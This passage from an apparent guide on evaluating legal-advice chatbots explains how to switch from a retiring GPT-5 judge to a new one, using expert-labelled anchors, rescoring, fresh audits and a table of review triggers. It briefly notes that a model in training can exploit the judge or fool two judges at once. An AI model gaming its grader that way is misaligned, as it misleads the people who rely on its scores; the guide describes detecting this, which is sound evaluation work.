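4. **Run both oracles together.** Give GPT-5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the anchors and several hundred recent answers, since Gemma's shift looked much larger on specially chosen items. Run each model twice to see how much its scores vary without a change of version.

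5. **Let the experts settle the differences.** Suppose the lawyers' labels average 0.70, GPT-5's 0.74 and Sol's 0.69. A drop of 0.05 in every chatbot's score after the switch would then come from the new oracle, not from worse answers. If the models clearly disagree on 40 anchors and the lawyers side with Sol on 28, Sol is probably the better oracle. Close agreement with GPT-5 is not the aim, because Sol could achieve it by repeating GPT-5's mistakes.

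6. **Rescore the old answers.** Even at ten times GPT-5's price, rescoring every answer in Landesberg and Narayan's study would cost $550, less than 28 expert labels. It is also more reliable than converting the old scores, and it puts every system on the same scale.

7. **Keep buying fresh expert labels.** The anchors can't reveal a problem with new laws or new kinds of answer. Each quarter, lawyers should grade a random sample of recent answers from every system, plus some of the answers that the oracle scored highest. Analyse the high-scoring group separately, because some overrating is normal there.

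The evaluator should also decide in advance what would lead them to review or replace the oracle. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests warning signs such as sudden saturation and gains that don't show up in real-world outcomes. It also recommends an expiry date for every major evaluation framework, after which someone has to validate it again.

| Trigger | Likely cause | Response |
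|---|---|---|
| Anchor scores shift by more than 0.02 | The provider has changed the model | Pause reporting and repeat the expert comparison |
| Anchors are steady, but fresh audits find larger errors | New questions, new facts or optimisation against the oracle | Update the reference material and audit each system separately |
| The oracle's score rises during training, but a judge from another family sees no gain | The system is exploiting the oracle | Stop training and have experts read the answers |
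| Nearly all answers get the same high score | The systems have outgrown the test or the oracle | Try harder prompts, then a stronger oracle |
| The provider announces a shutdown date | Retirement | Start running the replacement alongside the oracle |
| The expiry date passes | Time since the last validation | Validate the oracle again before using it |

For the third trigger, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a practical schedule. Every 20 training steps, it compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family on questions outside the training set. Experts should still check some of the answers, because a trained model can sometimes fool both judges.

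Anyone who still relies on GPT-5 through OpenAI's service should have it score the anchor set and their most important recent answers before December 11. After that date, they may have no way to tell how much of a change in scores comes from the new oracle.
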